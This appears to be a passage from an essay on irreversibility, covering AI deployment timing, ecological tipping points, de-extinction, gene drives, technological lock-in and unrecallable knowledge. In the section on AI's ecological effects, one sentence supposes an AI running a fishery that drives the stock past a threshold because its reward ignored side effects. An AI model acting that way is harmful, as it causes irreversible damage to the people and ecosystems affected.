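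In one illustration, the capability of available AI is 1 today and on average 1.8 next period. If the installed system captures 20% of the improvement, deploying now is worth −0.098, waiting 0.014 and piloting 0.117, so the firm should pilot. If it captures 80%, deploying now is worth 0.358 and is the best option. Deploying now becomes better than piloting at about 48%. A system that is easy to update therefore favours early commitment, much as a high r does in the worked example.

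If next period's average rises to 2.4 and the captured share stays at 20%, deploying now gains only 0.114 in value, while piloting gains 0.609. Faster progress can therefore be a reason to commit later. Tewari works at a venture firm that invests in AI, and he presents his numbers as illustrations. His model also leaves out harm to anyone outside the deploying company, so it explains why a company might hold back but does not show whether society should want it to.

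### What the argument needs

Every calculation in this section depends on assumed probabilities. In the worked example, with no cost of waiting and a 50% chance of the bad outcome, deploying now is better than waiting only if people can undo more than 90% of the loss. If the chance is 10%, the threshold falls to half, and at 5% waiting has no advantage. Bostrom's testing model starts by assigning equal probability to seven levels of risk from 1% to 99%. This is a way to represent ignorance, but it is still an assumption, and a government that can't assign any probabilities can't do these calculations.

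The learning must also arrive in time. If the chance that waiting reveals the outcome is q, waiting in the worked example is worth 10 + 60q, which is more than deploying now whenever q exceeds one-sixth, so even a fairly small chance of learning is enough. But q may be close to zero if harms show only after a technology has spread, the problem that David Collingridge described in 1980. Regulators face a similar difficulty with the timing of their own rules. The essay *Radical Optionality* argues that governments may lock in bad rules if they regulate AI too early and may lose the chance to govern it if they act too late.

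The argument also assumes a single decision-maker. Suppose two governments face the worked example, either can deploy, and the later gain or loss falls on both. If both wait, each expects 70. If one deploys while the other waits, the one that waited expects only 10, because it shares the gamble without the early earnings. Each should wait if it trusts the other to wait, and deploy if it doesn't. Bostrom concedes that his models treat the launch date as something that someone can set, although nobody fully controls it. He lists ways a pause could backfire, including secret programmes and development moving to less careful states.

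Even a single decision-maker working from agreed probabilities would have to choose whose losses to count. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have reason to want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable do. Häggström thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. We can't use an option-value calculation to decide whether he is right, because it adds up everyone's gains and losses and assumes that whoever does the calculation may act on the result.

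## Ecological irreversibility

The worked example in the previous section assumed that the share of a loss people can undo is known. For damage to an ecosystem or the climate, that share depends on why the earlier state does not come back. Natural processes may remove a pollutant very slowly. The system may stay in its new state after the cause has gone, which scientists call hysteresis. Or the information needed to restore the earlier state may no longer exist, as when a species dies out.

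### Slow removal

Suppose factories have released a gas into the air, and natural processes remove 2% of what remains each year. If every government bans the gas tomorrow, about half of it will still be there in 35 years, and 13% in a century.

Some substances persist long after people stop producing them. The chlorine and bromine compounds that thin the ozone layer, once used in refrigerators and aerosol cans, stay in the atmosphere for decades even after a ban, according to the United Nations Environment Programme. Carbon dioxide lasts longer. Oceans and plants take up roughly half of what people emit fairly quickly, but part of the rest stays in the air for thousands of years. Nuclear reactors produce plutonium-239, half of which remains after about 24,000 years unless somebody builds the kind of transmutation plant that Bergen discusses.

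People could in principle speed up the removal of carbon dioxide, but *Status of Earth system tipping points* (Armstrong McKay, Buxton and colleagues, 2025) calls the technologies for doing so hypothetical at the necessary scale. The review is a chapter of the second Global Tipping Points Report.

### The ball and the valleys

Ecologists often draw hysteresis as a ball in a landscape of valleys, or "basins". The ball's position is the present state of the system, and a valley is a state the system returns to after a small disturbance. The shape of the landscape depends on external pressure. Buhr and colleagues trace the popularity of such pictures to an article on critical transitions by the ecologist Marten Scheffer and others.

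When phosphorus washes from farms into a shallow lake, it feeds algae that shade out the plants holding the mud in place. The mud then stirs up and keeps the water murky, which stops new plants from growing. In an example with invented numbers, a clear lake turns murky once the inflow passes 10 tonnes a year, and a murky lake clears only once the inflow falls below 4.

At 2 tonnes the lake has only one stable state, with clear water. A storm may cloud the water, but it clears again. At 7 tonnes a murky state is also stable. The lake is still clear and looks much as before, but a bad storm could now shift it into the murky state. Just above 10 tonnes the clear state is no longer stable, and the lake turns murky even without a storm.

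The government then cuts the inflow back to 7 tonnes. A clear state is stable again at that level, but the lake stays murky, even though it was clear at 7 tonnes when the inflow was rising. It clears only when the inflow drops below 4 tonnes.

If the lower threshold lay below zero, even stopping the inflow entirely would not clear the lake. Buhr and colleagues describe a typology that treats this as a separate class, a stronger form of hysteresis that cannot be reversed. The climate scientist Tim Lenton, whom they quote, uses the term more loosely. He calls a change irreversible if the system fails to recover when the pressure returns below the tipping point, the threshold at which the change began to sustain itself. By his definition the lake's change to murky water is irreversible, although the farmers could clear it by using much less fertilizer.

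People can also help an ecosystem recover by changing which species live there, without changing the underlying environmental conditions. Global Tipping Points (2025) describes kelp forests off the Pacific coast of the US and Canada that sea urchins had eaten away. When sea otters returned, partly because people reintroduced them, they ate the urchins and the kelp recovered abruptly. The same summary lists shallow lakes in England and the Netherlands that cleared after people did change the conditions, by cutting phosphorus.

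A lake at 7 tonnes looks healthy, which makes it hard to decide in advance. According to one study in Buhr and colleagues' review, researchers without prior knowledge of a system generally can't tell whether it has passed a tipping point until they withdraw the pressure and see whether it recovers. By then it may be too late to avoid the tipping point, so the option value of waiting depends on finding out some other way, for example from models or the distant past.

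### From the ozone layer to the ice sheets

The ozone layer is the best large example of recovery. Governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to phase out CFCs and similar compounds, and because sunlight continually makes new ozone, the layer rebuilds itself as the compounds disappear. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the level of these compounds over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way back toward its earlier level. It also cites the 2022 international assessment, which projects that under current policies ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. A new assessment, due in full at the end of 2026, may revise these dates.

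The size of the ozone hole in a single year is poor evidence of the trend. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US agency for weather and oceans, attributed its size to an unusually strong ring of polar winds. The hole could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels.

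The ozone layer's recovery also depends on how completely emissions stop. The Montreal Protocol exempts ozone-depleting compounds that factories use up in making other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would leak. In *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) estimate that leakage is typically 3.6% and find that production is rising. If that continues, they expect recovery over the mid-latitudes to be delayed by about seven years.

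The damage built up over roughly 20 years and will take more than 60 to repair. This textbook success would probably count as irreversible under the older of the climate panel's two definitions, which compares those periods, but it would not under the newer one, which uses a horizon of a century.

The loss of an ice sheet is much less reversible. Greenland holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 7 metres. As the surface melts, it sinks to lower, warmer altitudes and melts faster. Below a critical height, the loss continues even if global warming stops or reverses. Armstrong McKay and colleagues put the threshold between 0.8 and 3.4°C of warming above pre-industrial levels. The world is now at about 1.4°C, so it may already have passed the threshold or have up to two degrees left. The collapse would take 1,000 to 10,000 years.

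After enough melting, the Greenland ice sheet may regrow fully only if greenhouse gas levels fall below those of pre-industrial times. In one climate model that Armstrong McKay and colleagues cite, this condition applies once the southern part of the sheet has lost enough ice to raise sea level by more than 0.4 metres, and full regrowth then takes tens of thousands of years. The 0.4-metre figure comes from a single model of intermediate complexity and could change. A separate study estimates that about 0.3 metres of sea-level rise from Greenland may already be unavoidable, whatever happens to emissions.

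The collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet would raise sea level by 3 to 5 metres. A 2023 modelling study found that one sector of the sheet had not passed its tipping point, but another from 2024 found that it may have. Armstrong McKay and colleagues now think that even 1°C of warming may be too high for a safe long-term limit and suggest 0.5°C. For both the Greenland and West Antarctic sheets, within a few decades it could be too late to reverse the loss, while most of the damage would arrive over centuries or millennia.

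Armstrong McKay and colleagues have high confidence that Arctic summer sea ice, unlike some other large bodies of ice, has no tipping point, because its extent more or less follows the temperature. The ice could therefore return if the temperature fell, but the animals that live on it may not return as easily.

### Coral reefs and lost species

The central estimate of the warming threshold for warm-water coral reefs is 1.2°C, which the world has passed, and the bleaching of 2023 to 2025 was the worst on record. According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre (2025), nearly a billion people and a quarter of marine life depend on these reefs. The Centre expects extensive reefs to be lost unless warming reverses, though small refuges may survive. Global Tipping Points says people could prevent permanent loss by bringing warming below 1.5°C and towards 1°C, and that reducing overfishing and pollution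 would help reefs hold out.

A reef could probably regrow from its refuges far sooner than Greenland's ice sheet could re-form, but only while the corals in those refuges are alive. An ice sheet can always form again eventually because it needs only cold and snow. The loss of Greenland's ice would therefore last longer, but the loss of a reef may be more final, so the two can't be ranked on a single scale. Forests fall somewhere between them. If the Amazon turned into something like savannah, there would be no viable path back to rainforest for several centuries, even if temperatures fell to today's level, according to Global Tipping Points' *Irreversibility and permanence of change* (2023).

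When a species dies out, its DNA is lost unless someone has kept cells or seeds. That DNA is the result of millions of years of chance and selection, and no known process would produce it again. DNA also doesn't contain everything that made the species, because animals learn from their parents and depend on other species.

### The dire wolf

In *Colossal Announces World's First De-Extinction* (2025), the Texas company Colossal Biosciences announced the "rebirth" of the dire wolf, an American predator extinct for more than 12,000 years, after three pups were born. According to Scientific American, the company's scientists read dire wolf DNA from a 13,000-year-old tooth and a 72,000-year-old skull, then edited 20 sites on 14 genes in grey wolf cells. They reported that dire wolves and grey wolves share 99.5% of their DNA. A wolf's genome has about 2.4 billion letters, so a 0.5% difference is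 about 12 million letters.

Within two weeks, the Canid Specialist Group of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) rejected the claim that the pups were dire wolves, or even proxies for them under IUCN guidelines. In *Conservation perspectives on gene editing in wild canids* (2025), the group saw no evidence that the pups differed physically from grey wolves or resembled dire wolves, whose appearance and behaviour nobody knows well enough to copy. The mammoths and giant ground sloths that dire wolves hunted are also extinct, and grey wolves now fill the dire wolf's ecological role. A zoologist who chaired the group that drew up the guidelines told the Science Media Centre that extinction is still permanent for now.

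Colossal defended calling its animals dire wolves by using the "morphological" concept, which defines a species by its appearance, whereas most biologists ask whether animals can interbreed and have fertile offspring. Its chief scientist has since said that the animals are grey wolves (Live Science, *'Our animals are gray wolves'*). In *IUCN SSC Alignment*, the company calls them "proxy" dire wolves and argues that its methods also help living species, citing four red wolves produced with the same technology.

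Colossal's critics have the stronger factual case, but a better proxy might still be possible. Whether it would reverse the extinction depends on the weights people choose under Verbruggen's account. After 1995, wolves from elsewhere restored a function in Yellowstone National Park by reducing the numbers of elk and deer, and the vegetation recovered. If grey wolves had died out everywhere, an edited relative that hunted elk in the same way might have helped the willows as much. But it would have been a new animal, so people who valued grey wolves for themselves would not have got them back. Colossal's dire wolf is also a new animal, and it cannot restore the original's function because the ecosystem in which dire wolves had that function no longer exists.

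The red wolves differ because living cells preserve genetic information that extinction destroys. Freezing cells from a declining species could therefore make a partial return possible, at least for its genes. The Canid Specialist Group worries that people who hear that extinction is reversible may take less care of the remaining animals.

### Technologies that reproduce

Released organisms can keep reproducing after people stop releasing them, whereas CFC production ends when the factories close. In 1935 Australian officials released cane toads in Queensland to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles and spread across the north of the country, where there are now many millions of them. The officials could have reversed their decision the next day, but within a few years a reversal would not have stopped the toads from spreading.

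Geneticists can now make the spread faster. An ordinary gene has an even chance of passing to each offspring, but a gene drive copies itself so that nearly all offspring inherit it. If mating is random, the copying never fails and the drive does its carriers no harm, an offspring lacks the drive only when it gets an undriven copy from both parents. The undriven share of the gene pool therefore squares itself in each generation:

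1 − q′ = (1 − q)²

Starting from a 1% share, an idealized gene drive reaches about 8% after three generations, 47% after six and more than 99% after nine. For an insect that breeds monthly, nine generations take less than a year. Real drives spread less well, partly because wild populations evolve resistance, but the window for reversal could still be very short. Catching the carriers might work in the third generation but would be hopeless by the seventh.

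### AI's ecological effects

AI's direct effects on the environment are those of a large industry. Data centres use water and electricity, some of which may come from burning gas or coal. Making chips requires mining, and discarded chips become waste. Some of these effects last a long time, since carbon dioxide from a data centre's power supply stays in the air as long as carbon dioxide from any other source. The larger AI's share of emissions, the more it adds to the risk of passing a threshold, but governments face the same kind of problem with steel and air travel.

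AI's more distinctive ecological risk is indirect and comes from what people or AI systems do with it. A model that helps biologists design useful organisms may also help somebody design one that spreads. An AI system in charge of a fishery could push the stock past a threshold if its reward ignored side effects. People could then easily switch the system off, but that would not restore the stock.

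In these cases the irreversible step is the release or the overfishing, and either can happen without AI. Many countries already require a permit to release a modified organism, whoever designed it. But permits do little to prevent accidents or deliberate harm, and more people could cause either if AI made such organisms easier to design.

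## Technological lock-in

Unlike released toads, which keep breeding whether or not people want them to, a machine stops when people stop fuelling, repairing and paying for it. Yet societies keep technologies that many of their members would rather not have.

### Why users stay

Some technologies improve as more people adopt them. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, gives the example of supersonic aircraft, which improved quickly once engineers had experience of flying them. Economists call this increasing returns, and it gives each new buyer a stronger reason to choose what earlier buyers chose. With network effects, the benefit comes directly from the other users. *Path Dependence*, an overview for economic historians, points out that a track gauge is more useful to a railway when more of its connecting lines use the same one. A company that preferred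 another gauge would have to convince its neighbours to switch or unload its wagons at every junction.

Past investment also keeps users on an older technology. Suppose an old type of plant costs 60 to run per unit of output and a new type costs 40, and building either adds 30. The owner of an old plant keeps it because running it costs 60, while building and running a new one would cost 70. Someone without a plant would choose the new type.

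Skills fade when nobody uses them, so a city that replaces its horses with lorries will eventually have no carters. Lawmakers also write rules around a technology, and the people who earn a living from it defend those rules. Bergen recounts that in 1957 the US Congress capped a nuclear company's liability for an accident at $60 million and committed another $500 million of public money, because private insurers would not cover more.

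### How early chance can settle the outcome

Arthur's best-known account of lock-in is *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each adoption of a technology makes it more valuable to later buyers. Buyers can't delay their choice or change it afterward.

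Suppose a buyer values the preferred technology at 10 and the other at 6.5, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value. If A has five adopters and B has two, a buyer who prefers B gets 12 from B and 11.5 from A, and chooses B. One more adopter of A raises its value to that buyer to 12.5, and the buyer chooses A instead. Buyers who prefer A choose it too, so from then on A's lead can only grow. The market locks in when either technology is four adopters ahead.

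Until then, the lead goes up or down by one with each buyer, like a gambler's winnings on a series of coin tosses. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* sets out the model in this form. The odds in this example are:

| A's lead over B | Chance that A takes the market | Average number of further buyers until lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 16 |
| 1 | 62.5% | 15 |
| 2 | 75% | 12 |
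| 3 | 87.5% | 7 |

If the first two buyers happen to prefer A, its chance of taking the whole market rises from 50% to 75%, even though neither technology has changed.

Reversing the outcome gets more expensive with delay. When A is four ahead, a subsidy of 1 on B is enough to win back the buyers who prefer B. After another 20 buyers have chosen A, its lead is 24, and the subsidy needed is more than 20.5. To reopen the contest at that point, a government could pay each new buyer just enough to choose B until the lead fell to three, which would take 21 buyers and cost about 294 on average. If it had acted when the lead was four, it would have needed to pay only one buyer, at an average cost of about 4. Arthur adds that small subsidies to the losing technology achieve nothing, while large ones can drive out the winner, so governments will find it hard to keep both in use.

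The model makes lock-in look more final than it often is. Arthur notes that two technologies can share a market if adoption eventually stops improving them. Buyers also replace the products they own, and newcomers offer features that the leader lacks. The Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns* mentions Facebook and Myspace as competitors in a market with increasing returns, but Myspace lost despite having the larger network first.

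In the example, A and B are equally good on average, so it hardly matters which one wins. Now suppose all buyers are alike, A starts at 10 and gains 1 per adopter, and B starts at 6 and gains 2. The first buyer chooses A, and so does everyone after. The eleventh buyer gets 20 from A, but would have got 26 from B if the first ten had chosen it. Each buyer chose the better option available at the time, but everyone after the fifth is worse off than if all the buyers had chosen B.

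### The typewriter keyboard

The QWERTY keyboard is the standard example of this kind of loss. Christopher Sholes arranged the keys in the 1870s to stop the type bars of his machine from jamming, a problem that later machines did not have. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that typists were stuck with an inferior layout because their training and machines depended on each other, each additional QWERTY typist made the layout more attractive to employers, and nobody could recover the effort of learning it. He repeated a claim, based on a wartime US Navy experiment, that retraining a typist on the layout August Dvorak patented in 1936 paid for itself within ten days.

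The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis describe the Navy study in *Typing Errors* (*Reason*, 1996). They searched several major libraries before finding a copy held by a group of Dvorak enthusiasts in Vermont. In the study, 14 typists retrained on Dvorak keyboards for 83 hours, and their average speed rose by 75%, from 32 to 56 words a minute. Another 18 typists had further training on QWERTY and gained only 28%.

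The Navy researchers measured the two groups differently, however. For the Dvorak typists, they compared the first test with the last. For the QWERTY typists, they compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, so some early progress counted as starting ability. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the first four tests was enough by itself to cut the measured gain on QWERTY by almost half. Earle Strong, an expert on office machines, reported that Dvorak, who owned the patent, had run the experiment himself.

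These criticisms leave little support for the claim that retraining paid for itself in ten days. An employer with its own typing pool could also have switched without waiting for anyone else, since a letter looks the same whichever keyboard the typist used. If retraining had paid off that quickly, it is hard to see why so few employers tried it. QWERTY may still not be the best layout, since about 40 keys allow more than 10⁴⁷ arrangements and hardly anyone has tested more than a few.

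The dispute led Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, to distinguish three degrees of path dependence, the influence of past choices on present ones. The first involves no loss, as when someone starts parting their hair on the left on a whim and does so for life. In the second, people regret a choice that is costly to change, but they could not have known better when they made it. In the third, people knew of a better, achievable alternative and failed to take it.

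Liebowitz and Margolis illustrate the three degrees of path dependence with the video formats VHS and Beta. The victory of VHS was first-degree if the two formats were equally good, second-degree if Beta turned out to be better in ways nobody could have predicted, and third-degree if most buyers already preferred Beta but each thought the others wanted VHS. Liebowitz and Margolis think that only the third degree is a market failure, and that it is rare. In their view, VHS was not inferior to Beta.

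Their third degree is hard to meet because they count the cost of getting everyone to agree like any other cost. If arranging a general switch would cost more than it gained, they conclude that staying put is efficient. This is a reasonable test of whether a market failed, but anyone judging how reversible a technology is should also consider the second degree. Suppose a city builds its transport around a fuel and later learns that the exhaust is poisonous. Nobody is to blame, but residents must still breathe the exhaust or pay to replace the network.

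Being stuck with a technology is therefore a loss only if a better alternative exists, and switching now makes sense only if the improvement exceeds the cost of switching. The keyboard is a weak example because the evidence for the alternative is poor. Nuclear reactors may be a stronger one. Most power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core. Cowan (1990) writes that this design is considered inferior to others but dominates because the US Navy had developed it heavily for submarines. By the time other designs were ready for the civilian market, light water was already established.

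### Collingridge's dilemma

Arthur's buyers know what each technology is worth to them today, but governments often have to make decisions about a technology before they know that. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a society can easily change a technology while it is new, but doesn't yet know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is clear, the technology is so embedded in the economy that controlling it is expensive, difficult and slow. One of his examples was the motor car. British commissioners who studied it in the 1900s thought its most serious problem was the dust it raised from unsurfaced roads.

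Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He recommended that decision-makers assume they may be wrong and favour options that let them find an error quickly and correct it cheaply. Bergen notes that Collingridge applied this to nuclear power, where he thought flexibility was essential to a good outcome. Large units with long construction times and high initial costs do badly by this standard. A half-built reactor produces no electricity, whereas a country that orders a hundred small wind turbines and stops after ten can still use those ten.

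In the earlier worked example, deploying a technology immediately was worth 20 if nobody could undo the loss. A more flexible technology, whose loss people could undo completely, would be worth 66 even if its later gain were 80 instead of 100.

Bergen points out that a technology becomes useful partly because people build routines and institutions around it. If a government kept the technology easy to abandon at every stage, people might never rely on it enough for it to do much good.

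### Nuclear power in four countries

Bergen compares how nuclear power developed in India, France and the United States between 1945 and 1980. He asks how well each programme's goals, institutions and machinery fitted together, and whether opponents had the information and legal means to exploit any conflict between them.

In 1954 the physicist Homi Bhabha proposed a three-phase plan for India's nuclear programme, meant to end in reactors running on the country's large thorium reserves. One government department ran both civil and military nuclear work, largely in secret, and answered directly to the prime minister. Critics had little information and hardly any official forum for raising objections. Bergen considers the programme largely irreversible, although nuclear power supplied only about 4% of India's electricity according to the figures he cites. India could have managed without its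 reactors far more easily than France could, so dependence on their electricity does not explain the lock-in.

France, where the share was over 75%, made a substantial change in reactor type. Its atomic energy commission had favoured a French gas-cooled design that was also good at producing plutonium for weapons. The state electricity company argued that the country should judge reactors by the cost of a kilowatt-hour. By the end of the 1960s it had won the argument, and France adopted pressurized water reactors based on an American design. Bergen calls this a partial reversal because France changed the type of reactor but kept nuclear power. The new reactors belonged to the light-water family that Cowan describes, so France moved from a national lock-in to the international one.

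In the United States, private companies built nuclear reactors, and a single federal commission both promoted and regulated them. Critics attacked this conflict of interest in the courts and elsewhere until Congress split up the commission in 1974. Stricter regulation raised costs, and by the end of the 1970s, around the time of the Three Mile Island accident, companies had stopped applying to build new plants. But the existing plants kept running and their waste remained, so Bergen doesn't count this as a full reversal.

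Germany went further after the Fukushima disaster in 2011. Its parliament set dates for closing every reactor, though reactors had supplied more than a fifth of the country's electricity the year before. The last three shut in April 2023. The phase-out required agreement among most of the political parties, other sources of electricity and about €2.4 billion in compensation to power companies. Critics say it kept coal plants running longer, and the country still has no permanent store for its high-level waste. Germany has met Bergen's first condition, stopping, but not the second, undoing the harm.

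Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009) use a model to argue that a society can break out of lock-in only if a force other than the market and the technology itself disrupts it. In Germany that force was a government responding to an accident abroad. Four countries and one technology are too few to show how often lock-in ends. But engineers could have closed reactors in any of the four, and the countries differed in whether anyone with the power to order closures wanted to, and in how much they were willing to pay.

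### Depending on one AI supplier

In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published an inquiry into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Their report compares these models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

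Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, summarizes the warning as follows: removing the models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. In their foreword, the chairmen attribute those years and billions to a general pattern, with Huawei as an example, that they fear AI will repeat. They write that replacing the models themselves "can take months of work", and that copies are much harder to trace than equipment because developers can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products.

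The companies' own evidence also suggests that replacing Chinese models would take months. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash, a food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of these models. DoorDash estimated that replacing one, which was embedded in a larger system, could take six months, and said it could drop most of the others almost immediately. A company under investigation has a motive to play down its dependence, so the estimate may be optimistic.

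Other companies have changed suppliers. Fortune (2026) reports that the startup Lindy replaced all its Anthropic tools with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Quartz (2026) reports that DoorDash's research lab found that one Chinese model and one newer Anthropic model both outperformed the Anthropic models it had used before, and cost less. Unlike Arthur's buyers, who keep their first choice permanently, these companies can reconsider whenever a better model appears.

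Switching could become harder. According to the committees, Chinese developers are selling at a loss with state support, and some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) suggests that data from the wide use of Chinese models in factories and robots may build up into advantages that American developers can't easily copy, which would be a case of increasing returns.

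Some users don't know they depend on a model they might want to switch from. Anysphere built its coding model Composer 2 on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and this became public only after an independent developer identified it. The committees' chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials" so that buyers can see which models a product contains. This would help with Collingridge's problem, since such a list is easy to keep from the start and much harder to reconstruct later.

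### Depending on AI in general

A company that drops one model can usually replace it with another. To stop using AI altogether, it would have to get people to do the work or go without it. Airbnb uses a Chinese model to summarize about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. At five minutes each, writing those summaries by hand would take about 2,600 people working eight hours every day. Airbnb would probably go without most of them, as it presumably did before.

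Other work, such as finding cancers, would have to continue without AI, and doctors may be getting worse at doing it unaided. Budzyń and colleagues, writing in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the drop.

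AI can also prevent people from acquiring a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin, who did the research at Anthropic, asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library and randomly assigned some of them an AI assistant. On a test afterwards, the programmers who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The experiment was small and covered one short task, so it doesn't show the effect of learning this way for years. Still, a profession needs newcomers to learn the work as well as experts to stay in practice.

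Neither result shows anything that training couldn't repair. Suppose 100 people can still do a job without AI, and each can train ten others in five years. There would be 1,100 experts after five years and 12,100 after ten. Starting from one expert, reaching 12,100 would take about twenty years. If no expert is left, people would have to rediscover the skill from whatever records exist.

In the 2000s, American weapons engineers had to recover the process for making Fogbank, a classified material last produced in 1989. The original engineers had kept few records, and most had since retired or left. The recovery took years and cost tens of millions of dollars, partly because the process had depended on an impurity whose importance the original engineers hadn't understood. Their successors succeeded because they were trained chemists and engineers who lacked only one narrow skill.

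Lock-in is therefore mostly a matter of cost, though the cost can be enormous, as it would be for the internet. It becomes closer to extinction when no one is left who can do the work without the system. General AI could cause this more widely than earlier technologies did, because it can replace related skills at the same time, including those people would use to recover the lost one. An AI system might also be able to teach people the work it took over, which would help if they wanted to leave because of its price or owner, but much less if they had stopped trusting what it told them.

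## Knowledge that cannot be recalled

Engineers had to rediscover how to make Fogbank because the skill had been lost unintentionally. Governments more often have the opposite problem of knowledge they would like the world to forget. An authority that publishes a dangerous method can reverse its policy the next day, but it cannot recall the copies already in circulation.

### Why publication is hard to undo

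The company that sold faulty heaters could collect them because it had sold a fixed number and its customers wanted refunds. Files are harder to collect because copying them costs almost nothing, and people who copy them need not tell anyone and gain nothing by giving up their copies.

Even near-complete cooperation would not be enough to recall a widely shared document. Suppose 1,000 people hold a file, and each independently has a 99% chance of deleting it on request. The chance that no copy survives is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. With ten holders, it would be about 90%. A recall can therefore work while only a few colleagues or reviewers have a document, but it stops being feasible soon after somebody puts the document online.

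Attempts to suppress knowledge can also backfire. In 1979 the US Department of Energy went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing a writer's conjectures about the hydrogen bomb. The case failed. The sociologist MacKenzie (1996) writes in *Knowing Machines* that the case drew attention to the article and in effect officially confirmed some of the writer's guesses.

Even if every copy vanished, other people could still find out the same thing. Suppose five other laboratories are working on a question, and each has an independent 20% chance of answering it within a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A laboratory that keeps its answer secret in these conditions gains some time, but probably not much else.

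### Knowing that, knowing how and having the file

Sometimes people learn only that a thing can be done. Sometimes they also learn how to do it, and sometimes they get a finished file that does it for them.

The fact that a technology is possible is the hardest knowledge to erase, since it fits in a sentence. MacKenzie compares learning it to watching someone ride a bicycle, which shows you that riding is possible but doesn't teach you how. Britain's first nuclear test, in 1952, weakened the French belief that only a superpower could build a bomb, and China's in 1964 had a similar effect on developing countries. Researchers who know that a problem has a solution will also keep going after failures that might otherwise have stopped them.

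Knowing how to do something usually takes more than instructions. The chemist Michael Polanyi called the rest tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people have but can't fully put into words. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis's article in the CIA's journal, gives the example of the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. In the 1930s, physicists who wanted to build one often failed without help from someone who had trained in the Berkeley laboratory that invented it, even though that laboratory had published many papers.

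A file can let people do things they lack the skill to do themselves. Someone who barely knows the rules of chess can beat a grandmaster by copying a chess program's moves. An expert's skill can fade without practice or be lost when the expert retires. The program's ability doesn't fade with disuse and remains available, though the program needs a computer to run.

### Could the world forget how to build the bomb?

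Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in a 1995 article, reprinted in *Knowing Machines*, that nuclear weapons could be uninvented, which many defence scholars deny. They accept that the published physics will survive anything short of social catastrophe. But they argue that designing and making a working weapon also takes tacit knowledge, which passes from person to person and dies out if no one practises it. If all design and production stopped for about two generations, a state that wanted the bomb again would have to reinvent it, even if it still had the old drawings.

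Part of their evidence comes from the wartime project. The physicist Eugene Wigner warned Edward Teller against joining the Los Alamos laboratory because he thought building a bomb would be easy once the nuclear material was ready. An early plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had not foreseen.

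The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories. By then designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they insisted that the programs did not replace judgement, which designers acquired by working beside experienced colleagues and seeing tests. During a voluntary pause in testing that began in 1958, some senior staff left and the younger ones came to trust the calculations more. A test after the pause showed that those calculations had badly underestimated how much weapons change with age. The sociologists' newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* put the number of fully experienced American designers at a few dozen.

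The last evidence is the record of countries that tried to copy a bomb. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American design from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but still took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Britain had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, but still took five years. Pakistan reportedly received a proven Chinese design and then needed several years to master it. An American official remarked that having a cookbook "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try".

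This record is weaker evidence than it looks. Almost every programme had to produce its own nuclear material as well as design a weapon, so the time they took does not show how long the design work alone would have taken. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, and also that the designers had a motive to stress their own judgement, because many opposed a ban on testing. But staff who favoured a ban agreed that the designers' skill mattered, as did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs.

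Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, which opened in 1952, is a better comparison. According to Dennis, its staff had access to all the written knowledge from Los Alamos, but their first two tests failed. They were also trying unusual designs, so their inexperience was probably not the only cause.

An experiment at the same laboratory provides evidence to the contrary. Livermore recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them to design one from unclassified sources. They succeeded, as Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* recounts. But they produced only a design on paper, and much of the skill that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe is in building the weapon.

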